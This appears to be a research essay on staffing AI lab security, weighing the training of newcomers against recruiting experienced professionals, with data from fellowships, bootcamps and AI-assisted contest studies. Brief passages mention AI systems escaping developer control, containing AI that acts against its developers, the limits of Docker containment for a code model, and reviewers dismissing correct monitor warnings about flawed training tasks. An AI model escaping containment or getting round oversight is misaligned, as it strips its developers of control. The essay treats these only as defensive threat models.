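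Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares teams at different skill levels, using results from a contest that the company, which sells security training, held in November 2025. In the contest, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5% of teams, which fits the idea that AI narrows the skill gap. The speed figures suggest that AI widens it. The best AI-assisted teams were about four times as fast as the best human teams, while *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the weaker ones were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without AI, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. The Hack The Box report describes no random assignment, so the teams that used AI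 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Together, the studies suggest that AI helps novices most with short, well-defined tasks whose answers somebody can check. No novice in these studies had to set priorities for an organisation or lead the response to a live intrusion. The models used were also old by late 2026. Basque and colleagues' participants mostly had a choice of models from 2024, and by spring 2026 Anthropic thought its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Newer tools may well help more than these results suggest.

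### Whether beginners would still learn

Even if AI makes beginners more productive, they may not become experts any sooner. The hopeful argument is that people learn from the cases they work on rather than the years they spend in the job. With an AI assistant to explain unfamiliar evidence, a beginner could work through several investigations in the time one used to take, and ask questions they might be embarrassed to ask a manager. In the study by Tariq and colleagues, people who began with the assistant did even better when they later worked alone. That is consistent with learning, but they saw only three emails at each stage and might have improved anyway. Among those who examined network traffic, 40% said they had learned a significant amount.

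The opposite worry is that beginners will get answers from AI tools without learning how to find them. Basque and colleagues found that people who worked out more of a program's missing names and notes themselves tended to understand it better, but found no such connection for names and notes the AI supplied. This is only a correlation, and people who understand more may write more notes.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) tested understanding more directly, by asking 35 programmers to find changes that researchers had planted in code. They found 88.5% of the changes when they had written the code themselves, 80% when they had written it with AI, and 67% when they had never seen it before. They understood the code they wrote with AI somewhat less well than the code they wrote alone, but better than unfamiliar code. The experiment didn't follow them for years,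 so it doesn't show whether such small losses add up over a career.

Some knowledge may also be hard to pass on in text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and Kleinman, 2026) compared novices with and without access to AI, 153 in total, on a series of hands-on laboratory tasks and found no significant difference in how many completed the whole series. Security work takes less manual skill, so AI may help more there. But an analyst also has to learn what is normal on a particular network or how a dishonest colleague behaves in an interview, and much of that is not written down for a model to learn from.

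Hack The Box shares CyberDesserts' worry that AI will take over the tasks on which beginners practise, and calls the resulting gap between beginners and experts a "Missing Middle". The argument is plausible, but the contest can't establish it, since it lasted only three days and counted challenges solved rather than tracking careers. Hack The Box also benefits if employers respond by buying more training.

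Automation can also create more need for judgement. In spring 2026 Anthropic used automated monitors to check the practice tasks on which it trains its models, and people had to decide what to do about each task the monitors flagged. Faulty tasks began to arrive faster than staff could deal with them. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in use too long. Security teams have the same difficulty with alarms about intrusions.

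If AI tools become good enough to turn beginners into experts quickly, labs may not need many beginners, because the same tools would help reassigned product engineers and let each senior team member do more. Mission-driven newcomers would gain most if AI shortened their training by several years but labs were still short of people when they finished. Nobody knows how long these conditions would last.

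## Whether junior entrants were useful

Most people who took the advice spent their first years as juniors. A junior can be useful by doing work that protects an organisation now, such as sorting through alarms so that an experienced colleague can concentrate on the worst ones. A junior who costs more than they contribute may still be worth employing if they will become senior in time. Newcomers may also be useful in research, policy or organising jobs connected with lab security, which may need little seniority in security. Someone who does poorly at immediate protective work could still be useful in the other two ways.

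### Anthropic's security team in 2022

Jeffrey Ladish says that in 2022 he and Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, were the company's whole security team, and that both were part-time. At first, this seems to prove that a lab can manage without senior people.

But Ladish was not a beginner when he ran security at Reserve and started his consultancy. He had already been a security engineer at Concur Technologies, a software company. He says he has helped dozens of technology companies, philanthropic organisations and projects concerned with existential risk to set up secure systems. He was still far from a veteran of defending against states, and in 2024 he told an audience that some of them had much more experience than he did of defending AI companies.

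The case shows that someone with a few years' experience could be useful to a young lab while much of the basic work remained to be done. In 2022 Ladish was advising organisations to start with up-to-date devices, encryption and logins that require more than a password. These measures are cheap, and introducing them does not require experience of defending against a foreign intelligence service. A 22-year-old straight from university might have managed some of them too, but Ladish's case does not show whether one could.

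Nor do we know how well the two men protected the company, because there is no public record of who tried to break in that year. Ladish remembered it as a nervous time, when so few people were working on the problem that he thought they were badly behind. The two may also have had help from Nova DasSarma, who worked on both infrastructure and security at Anthropic for at least part of that year. The company then quickly expanded the team under an experienced head, so it evidently did not think two part-timers were enough.

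### Access and supervision

Security staff often need more access than other employees. An analyst investigating an alarm may have to read colleagues' messages, and an engineer repairing a server may need an administrator's password. When a lab gives this access to a new recruit, a spy has one more person to bribe or deceive. In 2020 intruders, probably teenagers, tricked a few Twitter employees into giving up their credentials, then used the company's internal tools to take over the accounts of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others. Experienced employees fall for such tricks too, but new ones haven't yet learned what a normal request looks like at that company, and their colleagues don't know them well enough to notice if they start behaving oddly.

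A lab can start juniors on test systems and require a colleague's approval for anything sensitive. These rules are sensible, but they leave the junior with less to do and take up the colleague's time. The lab also can't investigate recruits as thoroughly as an intelligence agency would, because employment law limits what it may ask them.

Senior colleagues' time is scarce. 80,000 Hours says that AI security has far more junior than senior people, and that anyone who can direct juniors productively therefore has a lot of leverage. How much leverage they have depends on how much time they spend supervising each junior.

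The following numbers are invented. Suppose a senior works 40 hours a week, and each week a junior who has settled in does work that would have taken the senior 10 hours. The first junior takes up 4 hours of the senior's week for instructions, checking and correcting mistakes. Each further junior takes 2 hours more than the one before, because the easiest tasks to hand over are already taken and the juniors increasingly get in each other's way. The table measures everyone's work in the hours the senior would have needed to do it.

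| Juniors | Senior's hours spent supervising | Senior's own work | Juniors' work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 18 | 22 | 30 | 52 |
| 4 | 28 | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The third junior adds 2 hours to the total, the fourth adds nothing and the fifth reduces it. This total counts junior and senior hours equally, even though juniors can't do all of the senior's work. If the lab needs 25 hours a week of work that only the senior can do, such as deciding which weaknesses to leave unfixed, it can take on at most two juniors, because a third would leave the senior with only 22 hours.

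The answer depends on how good the juniors are. If each did 16 hours' worth of work a week, even the fifth would add something, though the senior would then do nothing but supervise. In the first months, a newcomer may do only 3 hours' worth a week and still need 4 hours of supervision, which over 26 weeks loses the team 26 hours. Once the junior reaches 10 hours' worth, the team gains 6 hours a week and makes up the loss in a little over four weeks. A junior who stays for two years adds about 440 hours, or eleven weeks of a senior's work, but one who leaves after six months has taken up more time than they contributed.

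Mentoring programmes in AI safety give a rough idea of how many newcomers each mentor takes on. At MATS (2025), a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, 57 mentors worked with 98 fellows in the summer of 2025, or about 1.7 fellows per mentor. Later cohorts had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to an analysis of MATS admissions. Mentors at SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, choose to give between 2 and 10 hours a week. A full-time manager could probably supervise more people than these mentors do. SPAR also typically looks for mentors with only about as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS fellow. Someone a few years ahead of a newcomer can therefore supervise a research project, but relying on such a supervisor would be risky for a team that might have to handle a live intrusion.

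### Small organisations with nobody to check

A junior at a small organisation may have no supervisor. 80,000 Hours says that many AI safety organisations are small and have few staff with practical security experience, so newcomers to the field may not be managed closely and need to be comfortable working without much feedback. A veteran can cope with this, but a beginner won't know which decisions need a second opinion.

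The danger of appointing a newcomer is false confidence. Suppose a research group of ten appoints a keen graduate to look after security. The graduate gives everyone a password manager and a physical login key, but doesn't know that three former contractors can still open the group's files. The director, relieved that somebody is finally dealing with security, starts storing a lab's confidential documents alongside those files. The group is better protected than before, but it may now lose far more in an intrusion because those documents used to be kept elsewhere.

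Ladish warned in 2022 about a similar mistake. A developer who worries that a code-writing model might be a security threat runs it in a Docker container, a common way of separating a program from the rest of the computer, and decides that this is enough. Someone with more experience would ask how a program might get out of the container. Even people who know the right answer make slips, and Bloomfield described a campaign aide who mistyped a reply about Podesta's email. A small group may have nobody to catch such errors.

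A small group that can't hire a senior security expert should still have someone in the role. A careful beginner can set up physical security keys and install software updates promptly, and most of the benefit of these measures comes from having them at all. The group could pay an experienced outsider to check the work for a few days a year. The beginner should also tell the director plainly what they have not checked, though that takes some courage in a first job.

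### Training future seniors

Nobody seems to have published how many people who followed the 2019 advice have since become senior. A study of this would not be hard to design, since it would need to record only who started, what jobs they had two and five years later, and whether they had ever led the response to a real intrusion. The available figures come mostly from programmes that recruit for AI safety in general, and these programmes have an interest in looking successful.

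80,000 Hours favours people who already have security experience, but in 2026 it suggested three ways for beginners to enter the field. They can quickly become expert in one subfield, such as a single method of verifying what AI hardware is doing; join a fellowship such as MATS, Astra or SPAR; or work with a leading academic or research centre in the field, such as Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

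Fast specialisation makes sense because some of these subfields are so new. A person with twenty years in network security is twenty years ahead of a graduate in that subject, but perhaps only two or three years ahead in methods for checking whether a data centre is secretly training a large model. The graduate could catch up in these methods and become someone veterans consult. But they would still be a junior in everything else, and 80,000 Hours warns that what people build in this field may not get much use. If the chosen method doesn't work, the specialist has to find another subject.

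The fellowships report high placement rates. MATS had 527 alumni by 2026 and says that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. It offers a track in systems security, but the figure is not broken down by track, so it does not show whether any alumni have worked in network defence. MATS scheduled its autumn 2026 cohort for 28 September to 4 December, so the outcomes for that cohort's security fellows are not yet known.

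MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. According to the analysis of that survey, the results are best read as an upper limit because alumni chose whether to answer and successful ones were more likely to do so. The analysis also counts all 18 respondents from one recent cohort as working at a frontier lab and 94% of them as working at an AI safety organisation, so either the categories overlap almost completely or the responses were coded incorrectly.

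The most common single reason respondents gave for thinking the fellowship had helped them was better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. But a stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference received 75 mentions combined. If that pattern holds for security fellows, much of what they gain is a way into the field rather than the ability to do a senior job. That could still be valuable for a good engineer who knows nobody at a lab.

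MATS's contribution is even harder to judge because the program is very selective, and many of the people it selects would have found good work anyway. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers.

Constellation, which runs a research centre in Berkeley, makes a similar claim to MATS. Its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that more than 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, again with no figure for security. An earlier Constellation notice listed AI security engineering and research among the areas fellows could choose, but the *Astra Fellowship* announcement for the 2026 round names only an empirical stream and one for strategy and governance. Fellows receive about $8,000 a month for five months, so for a graduate the fellowship compares well with studying alone without pay.

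SPAR asks for much less commitment. Its mentees can stay in their job or degree because they work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months. SPAR says its spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, some of them in security. Its description of its work, *Research program for AI risks*, includes preventing the theft of model weights. A student could find out in one term whether they like the subject. But a few hundred hours on a research project will not give them much practice with intrusions, and there appear to be no public figures on how many of SPAR's security mentees went on to work in the field.

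One general AI safety course has shown how a programme could estimate its own effect. Its organisers found that 123 of 342 alumni worked roughly full-time on AI safety, 105 of whom had not done so before. Only 20 of those 105 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and the organisers believed that most of the 20 would not otherwise have entered the field. The other 85 had already hoped to work in AI safety, and the course may mainly have helped them get there sooner. A security programme's results would be much more informative with this breakdown than as a single percentage.

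### The bootcamps

Short, intensive courses in AI security appeared at about the same time as the fellowships began to offer security projects, and they are cheap by the standards of the profession. Good Ventures, the foundation which supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, records a grant of $42,807 for a course of several weeks for students interested in AI safety (*Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, 2024). It also records a grant of $223,134 to the AI company Conjecture for a four-week course with twenty places, or about $11,200 per place.

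The second grant appears to have paid for AI Security Bootcamp, which a Conjecture engineer was due to lead in London in August 2025. It was for people who were fairly new to security but already had a working knowledge of machine learning. They would study cryptography, networks, the security of AI hardware and attacks on AI models, mostly through exercises in pairs, and spend the last week on a project with a mentor.

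AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* describes a course of two to six weeks that requires no security background. Each day covers one weakness and one defence against it. Participants usually hear about a famous intrusion in the morning, such as the 2013 theft of data from the American retailer Target, and then spend most of the day setting up the defence that was missing in a laboratory. One day covers detection and response, and another covers incident response and future defences.

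The syllabus covers a lot for a short course, but two days are not enough to prepare somebody to lead a response. The organisers aim only for graduates to understand the main defences, put them in place and take part sensibly in discussions of security plans. An AI researcher who learned that much could be useful without joining a security team, for instance by noticing that a colleague's experiment gives a model access it doesn't need.

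Neither programme seems to have published placement figures. AI Security Bootcamp gave no results from its London course when it announced its second edition, a seven-day course in Singapore in April 2026. The new course offered 10 to 12 places and was for experienced security professionals instead of beginners. The organisers chose not to repeat the beginners' course, but they did not say that the beginners had disappointed them. They also timed the new course to coincide with two security conferences in Singapore, where experienced professionals would be easy to find.

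Without outcome data, the best argument for the beginners' version is its low price. The grant probably cost less than a year's salary for a senior security expert, so it could have been worthwhile if just one of the twenty London participants eventually took a senior job that a lab would otherwise have filled badly. But the course also took up to 80 weeks of the participants' own time, and that one person might have become senior without it.

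### Research, policy and organising

The shortage of people is easier to see in research than in the labs' own teams, and the research field is small enough that one competent newcomer is a noticeable addition. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) looked at five neglected problems, including model theft and the detection of AI systems that escape their developers' control. Chaver estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on them, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full-time. For some problems the estimate was below ten.

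Policy research can also affect what labs do. Chaver points out that the RAND report on model weights became a voluntary industry standard and appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was the first to publicly promote a way to verify the location of AI chips. The idea later appeared in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature.

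These successes do not show that beginners can do the work alone. RAND's report drew on interviews with experts, and Chaver says research organisations need people with strong technical security backgrounds as well as policy skills. A junior researcher could find the experts, check what they say against published cases and draft much of the text, but would struggle to decide who was right when two experts disagreed about level 5. A security veteran is unlikely to spend weeks reading draft legislation, so the two can be more useful together than apart. Adoption is also limited, since labs that cite RAND's levels still fall well short of the higher ones.

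Organising is probably the work that depends least on technical seniority. The AI Security Forum brings together specialists in AI, security and policy, and its advisers include Jason Clinton of Anthropic and a former head of security at Google DeepMind. A capable 24-year-old can invite such people, choose a subject worth their time and introduce those who should meet. Ladish said that an event at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, had attracted about 100 people, which he took as one sign of progress since 2022. But attendance is weak evidence that anybody changed jobs or protected a lab better as a result.

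### Infrastructure and IT specialists

Once security had become a popular career in the EA community, a security adviser who had mentored its members for several years began to worry about an oversupply of security specialists. People kept asking how to retrain as one. The adviser argued on the EA Forum that an oversupply would be a mistake, and would not even be best for security. Organisations working on AI risk also needed people to run their IT, write software and build the cloud systems on which they test models.

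The adviser's main reason was that people with good general technology skills made an enormous difference to security. They knew the fundamentals and could build a system that was reliable and possible to secure, often better than a security specialist could. An organisation with an IT team and one security specialist was therefore likely to be safer than one with a whole security team and no other technologists. People already studying infrastructure or software did not need to switch, and could still move into security later.

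If a research group's staff share one administrator account because nobody has time to set up separate ones, an IT engineer who can set them up would help more than a second security specialist who repeats the warning. Anthropic's reassignment of product engineers in 2026 fits this argument. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, apparently a guide for job candidates, places corporate IT and building secure tools for developers inside the security department, alongside teams for hardware and incidents.

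The adviser gave no figures and did not say how many specialists would be too many. The argument is also stronger for a small nonprofit than for a frontier lab, which already has hundreds of good engineers and can hire more. Another engineer will not give the lab someone who can judge what a foreign intelligence service will try next. But newcomers who do infrastructure work will have spent years building things an AI safety organisation needs, even if they never become senior defenders, which is often not true of those in entry-level security jobs.

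## Persuading experienced security professionals to join

An engineer who has defended networks for fifteen years already has the experience that takes newcomers longest to gain. To be useful to an AI lab or a safety organisation, they still have to learn something about AI, and they have to want the job. If enough such engineers would move, people worried about lab security could concentrate on recruiting them and encourage only a few students to enter the field.

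The alternative to training newcomers is to try to interest experienced security professionals in the problem, by explaining why the theft or escape of a powerful model could do harm far beyond the company that made it. This goes further than ordinary hiring, where a lab might offer a better salary but doesn't try to change what people care about.

### From a forum comment to standard advice

The idea of persuading experienced professionals is as old as the advice to newcomers. In 2019, the commenter who doubted that security careers reliably make people good at security concluded that it might be worth the EA movement's effort to make people already far into the field more concerned about global catastrophic risks. The commenter, who had once tried to hire a security officer, also still thought it worthwhile for members of the movement to try security careers.

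The post that the comment responded to gives a good argument for this approach. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected security jobs in their field to appeal more to experts who cared about global catastrophe than to equally good experts who didn't. If they were right, an expert who is persuaded to care should be as willing to take the job as a motivated newcomer who has trained for it, and would be available years sooner.

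Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described how unwilling experts without that concern could be to change jobs. In an interview excerpted in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), he recalled asking a security professional to look out for people the foundation might hire. The professional laughed and said that everyone asked that, and that all the good people already had exciting jobs that paid a huge amount for very little work. Karnofsky concluded that more people should enter the profession, but the story also shows that a recruiter would have to give veterans in such jobs a strong reason to leave.

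By 2026 the commenter's proposal had become standard advice. 80,000 Hours headed its 2026 review "Recommended for those with security experience" and advised experienced readers to start applying for jobs right away, because they may be hired faster than they expect. In the review, it thanked Bloomfield, Chaver of Coefficient Giving, and Nitzan Shulman of Heron, which advises security professionals on moving into AI. Their views agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never spoken to each other.

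### Chaver's estimate

Chaver reached her total of about 120 people by listing the organisations working on each problem and estimating how many people at each contributed to relevant projects. She put the full-time equivalent at perhaps 40 to 60, so the average contributor spent a third to a half of their working week on this work.

She called the investigation "relatively shallow" and said she had probably missed independent researchers and unpublished work. She presented the results as her own opinions rather than Coefficient Giving's. Her job there is to build up the field, and she was previously a product manager at start-ups, according to AI Security Forum's *Speakers*.

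Chaver's figure of 120 can't include most of the people who work on security at the labs, since Anthropic alone had roughly 115 to 230 people in security or closely related work at the end of 2025, by the estimate given earlier. She was counting people who advance the field with existential risk in mind, which may exclude somebody who keeps a lab's login system running. Her figure is therefore a poor guide to how well staffed the labs are, but it is more useful for judging how much difference one recruit could make outside them. Even if she missed half the field, ten good people would be a noticeable addition.

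Chaver thought the field most lacked mid-career security engineers from frontier labs, very large cloud companies or national security. It also lacked people who had worked in depth with machine learning systems, particularly on infrastructure and hardware, and people who could write technical standards or persuade policymakers and industry. Organisations that develop new defences need someone who can test those defences by attacking them as a state would. Very few beginners have any of this experience.

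Her list also shows a limit to what persuasion can achieve. When a lab's security engineer moves to a nonprofit, the lab has a vacancy, and in the short run the world has no more senior defenders. Hiring from a cloud company may have a similar drawback, since labs depend on such companies for computing power. The move still makes sense if the engineer was doing something less important, such as protecting a shopping website, or if the new work will help several labs at once.

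One advantage veterans have over a newcomer who quickly masters a single new method is that their skills are broader. Chaver thought people with the skills she listed could work on any of the five problems, and switch to another fairly easily if the first proved intractable, because many of the techniques are the same.

The candidates don't all have to be security specialists, either. The adviser who warned of an oversupply of security specialists notes in *We need non cybersecurity people too* that technologists commonly move between specialisms. An engineer with fifteen years in cloud infrastructure would have to learn some security and some AI, but probably much less than a graduate would.

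### Learning AI and learning security

The case for recruiting experienced security professionals depends on AI being quicker to learn than security. According to 80,000 Hours, most of what these professionals need to know about AI is conceptual, and they can teach it to themselves or learn it at work. Security requires the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, which takes time and practice to develop. The organisation also says that most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little hands-on security experience, and sometimes don't realise that their ideas overlap with existing security work. An experienced security colleague could help them avoid duplicating that work.

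The length of the available courses fits this. Bootcamps that teach AI security to experienced professionals last about a week, whereas Jason Clinton took 18 months to turn Google software engineers into members of a security team. But the comparison is rough, because Clinton's engineers had to be ready to protect real systems by the end, and a week's course may only prepare someone to begin. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving security veterans and AI researchers the same six months of training and then having both defend the same system.

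The review's own list of shortages suggests that learning AI isn't always so easy. The review says demand is greatest in infrastructure security, hardware and verification (checking what AI developers are really doing with their chips). The list also includes "the rare person" who combines deep security experience with a real understanding of how modern machine learning systems work. Such people would probably not stay rare for long if veterans could gain that understanding in a few weeks.

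The most likely explanation is that different jobs need different amounts of AI knowledge. Someone who protects a data centre's network has to know where the weights are and which programs need to read them, and could learn that in the first month. Someone who designs a way to detect secret training runs has to know what training looks like from outside, how a developer might disguise it and how much the checks would slow things down. A security expert may need a year or more to learn this, and a machine learning engineer might learn the security side just as quickly.

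Besides these specialisms, the review lists other especially valuable experience: national security, cryptography, network security, threat modelling, and red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to test the defences). Management experience is useful too, because the field has so many juniors to direct. A veteran who can manage four of them may be more useful here than in a bank's security department, where other managers could do the same.

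Like Bloomfield's contractors, an experienced security professional may find it harder to drop old habits than to learn something new. Someone who has spent twenty years considering only an employer's losses may agree completely with a course on the wider dangers of AI and then return to their old way of judging risk.

### How organisations recruit veterans

Since about 2025, several organisations have offered experienced people ways to enter the field. Heron gives standalone career advice, which Chaver recommends to anyone with the skills she listed. Coefficient Giving offers grants to people who think they could contribute but have no particular job in mind, or who want to prepare to start an organisation. These grants matter most to someone with a mortgage who would otherwise have to find a new job before leaving their current one.

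Heron also runs a research programme for professionals with a strong background in security or cryptography, who need no experience of AI. The listing *Heron AI Security Fellowship* describes four months of remote work in small teams with expert advisers, for 8 to 30 hours a week. Fellows receive $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete, which is little by the standards of the profession, but at eight hours a week they can keep their jobs. A sceptical engineer can therefore use evenings and weekends to find out whether the work is interesting.

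The bootcamps have moved in the same direction. After the Singapore course for experienced professionals in April 2026, BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, advertised two more for the same kind of student that summer. The movement's *Opportunities Board* listed a seven-day course in Las Vegas and one in London with exercises in attack and defence. Conferences provide a gentler introduction. At the AI Security Forum's Las Vegas meeting in August 2025, a workshop on verifying what a computing cluster is doing included time to discuss how the audience could get involved.

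None of these organisations appears to have published how many people changed jobs as a result, but there are individual examples. Asher Brass was a cybersecurity officer in Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, and led a team at a company that protects medical devices. He is now a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and a co-founder of Heron. His career shows that an experienced person can make the move, but a list of conference speakers leaves out everyone who considered it and stayed where they were.

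### Whether veterans accept the arguments

The 2019 commenter knew security people who rejected EA's worries about catastrophe but often had similar worries of their own, for example that surveillance could lead to a totalitarian state that nobody could overthrow. They were willing to believe that technology could do lasting damage to the world, but disagreed with EA about how.

Harriet Farlow gives a more hopeful explanation in *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. Farlow was an acting technical director at the Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic intelligence agency, and later founded the AI security company Mileva Security Labs. She argues that most professionals have not rejected these concerns, but think about ransomware, data breaches and fines because that is what their employers pay them to prevent.

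Experienced security professionals are also tired of AI. For more than a decade, vendors have sold them supposedly revolutionary products, many of which did little, and some doubt even the claims made for Anthropic's Mythos model. Farlow adds that essays on LessWrong don't reach them, because they learn about new risks from security blogs, videos and their own conferences. She told TechNadu's *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios* that in 2021 she was often the only person giving a talk devoted to AI security at the mainstream conferences.

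Her company advertises its course to employers as training in compliance, governance and risk management. Participants train a machine learning model, build a system around it and see what happens when someone manipulates it. The course also covers the dangers of advanced AI. By the end, she says, they "without fail" tell her that they are alarmed and think somebody should do something.

This is encouraging, but Farlow sells the course, as she points out, and people tend to be polite when giving their teacher feedback at the end of a course. Her participants had also chosen AI security, or their employers had chosen it for them. The commenter was describing acquaintances in 2019, before most people had used a capable AI model. Both could be right about the people they met, but we can't infer from either account what share of the profession could be persuaded now.

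Events may persuade more security professionals than any course. When the team behind the web browser Firefox first used Mythos, it fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of the previous year, according to 80,000 Hours. Security engineers who dismiss talk of superintelligence can still check the list of repaired bugs themselves. The list shows only that models are powerful hacking tools, but that is enough to make them worth stealing.

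Recruits can do much of the work without accepting the wider argument. Farlow found that professionals readily see protecting AI systems from outside attackers as their job. An engineer who thinks the movement's fears are nonsense can still be excellent at keeping Chinese intelligence out of a data centre, provided the lab has told them which attackers to plan for. Belief matters more when nobody has told the engineer what to protect, and in work on containing AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, which Chaver thought hardly anyone outside the AI safety community would take up.

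### Where they would work

Veterans who are persuaded to join may still struggle to find a suitable job. Farlow says that interested professionals often can't work out what to do next, because most of the jobs they find concern ordinary companies' use of AI. Chaver likewise says that policy research groups such as RAND could take on more people, but few organisations outside the labs turn those groups' proposals into working technology. Many proposals have no organisation to develop them. A successful recruitment campaign could quickly produce more willing engineers than these organisations could employ. Some recruits would then have to start new organisations. Chaver's foundation invites applications from people who want to do this, but many good engineers don't want to run a company.

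The existing nonprofits may not suit a veteran either. A senior engineer at a bank or a cloud company has colleagues who can spot a mistake, an established budget and a manager who understands the job. A small safety organisation may offer none of these, and someone used to them may well miss them. Working in a group would help. Heron's fellows work in teams, and the field is so small that many organisations write papers together or share offices.

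Frontier labs do offer experienced colleagues, and they pay so well that they may outbid everyone else. Karnofsky thought AI companies might eventually be able to hire all the best security people, though he considered that some way off at the time. If that happens, the labs will need no help from a movement, and nonprofits will find it even harder to keep the people they have persuaded. Even a nonprofit that matched the pay of an ordinary security job would be competing with a much better offer.

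When a lab hires a recruit whom a nonprofit wanted, the lab's own security benefits because the recruit is now defending its weights. But this takes talent away from research that a lab has little reason to fund, such as ways for outsiders to check its claims. Karnofsky also argued that a company can't add security at the last moment, because its habits and systems take years to build. If a lab waits until it can afford everyone, its new experts may spend their first years undoing old decisions.

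A security practitioner with 15 years' experience argues in *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* (2026) that the labs are the wrong place for most senior security experts. Banks, hospitals and software companies are connecting AI systems to their own data, and many of the harms occur there. The practitioner accepts that protecting model weights requires concentrating some scarce specialists, but puts security staffing at about one to one and a half people per hundred employees, so a hospital group with 300 staff might have three or four. If a recruiter persuades the best of them to join a lab, the hospitals lose much of their protection. The move may still be worthwhile if the theft of a frontier model would be far worse than a break-in at a hospital, but the recruiter should take into account the value of the expert's old job.

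The same practitioner has reviewed nearly a thousand applications over a decade and found some frauds among them, including criminals who controlled networks of hijacked computers and people abroad who claimed to live in the United States. A campaign that invites thousands of strangers to protect the most valuable secrets in AI will also attract a few frauds. Experienced candidates have a longer history for an employer to check than graduates do, but an intelligence service can also recruit someone whose history is genuine.

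### A hundred veterans and a hundred newcomers

We can use invented numbers to see what the choice between the two strategies depends on. Suppose a recruiter approaches 100 security professionals with suitable experience, and 10 of them move to a relevant job within a year. The earlier calculation gave an expected six senior people from 100 newcomers about seven years after they start in 2027.

| Illustrative case | Senior people gained | When they are ready |
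|---|---|---|
| 100 newcomers, starting assumptions | 6 | After about seven years |
| 100 newcomers, AI advances sooner | 2.4 | After about seven years |
| 100 professionals, 10 move | 10 | Within a year |
| As above, but 5 would have moved anyway | 5 | Within a year |
| As above, but 8 would have moved anyway | 2 | Within a year |
| 10 move, but only 3 can lead a defence against a state | 3 | Within a year |

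When senior people start matters more than whether there are ten or six of them. If human defenders are needed until the start of 2040, ten professionals who move by the start of 2028 will have done 120 years of senior work between them. In that case the newcomers supply 12 senior people rather than six, but they start in 2034 and do only 72 years. If the need ends at the start of 2033, the professionals will have done 50 years and the newcomers none. Even if the need continued, the newcomers would not catch up until 2064, or perhaps ten years earlier if the professionals retire in the meantime.

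The table's comparison is also biased against the professionals, because it counts them when they have only talked to a recruiter, but counts the 100 newcomers after they have agreed to change careers. If one in ten students who hear the advice takes it, the movement has to reach 1,000 students to get those 100 newcomers, and from them six senior people. Each newcomer spends seven years finding out whether the plan works, while a professional who says no has spent an hour.

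The comparison depends mainly on how many of the ten would have moved without the recruiter. Labs already advertise to these people and offer them a great deal of money, so a recruiter can easily take credit for someone who was about to apply. If eight of the ten were going to move anyway, the campaign has gained two people, and it would have to approach 300 people to match the newcomers' six. That may be possible in a profession of about five million, but far fewer have fought off a state attacker and are free to work in the United States or Britain. The newcomers' total should be reduced in the same way, since some of them would have gone into security without encouragement, but they are still years away from being drawn in by lab salaries.

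Heron could measure this better than anyone. It could ask its fellowship applicants whether they are already looking for AI security jobs, and a year later compare the jobs of those it accepted with those of applicants it narrowly turned down.
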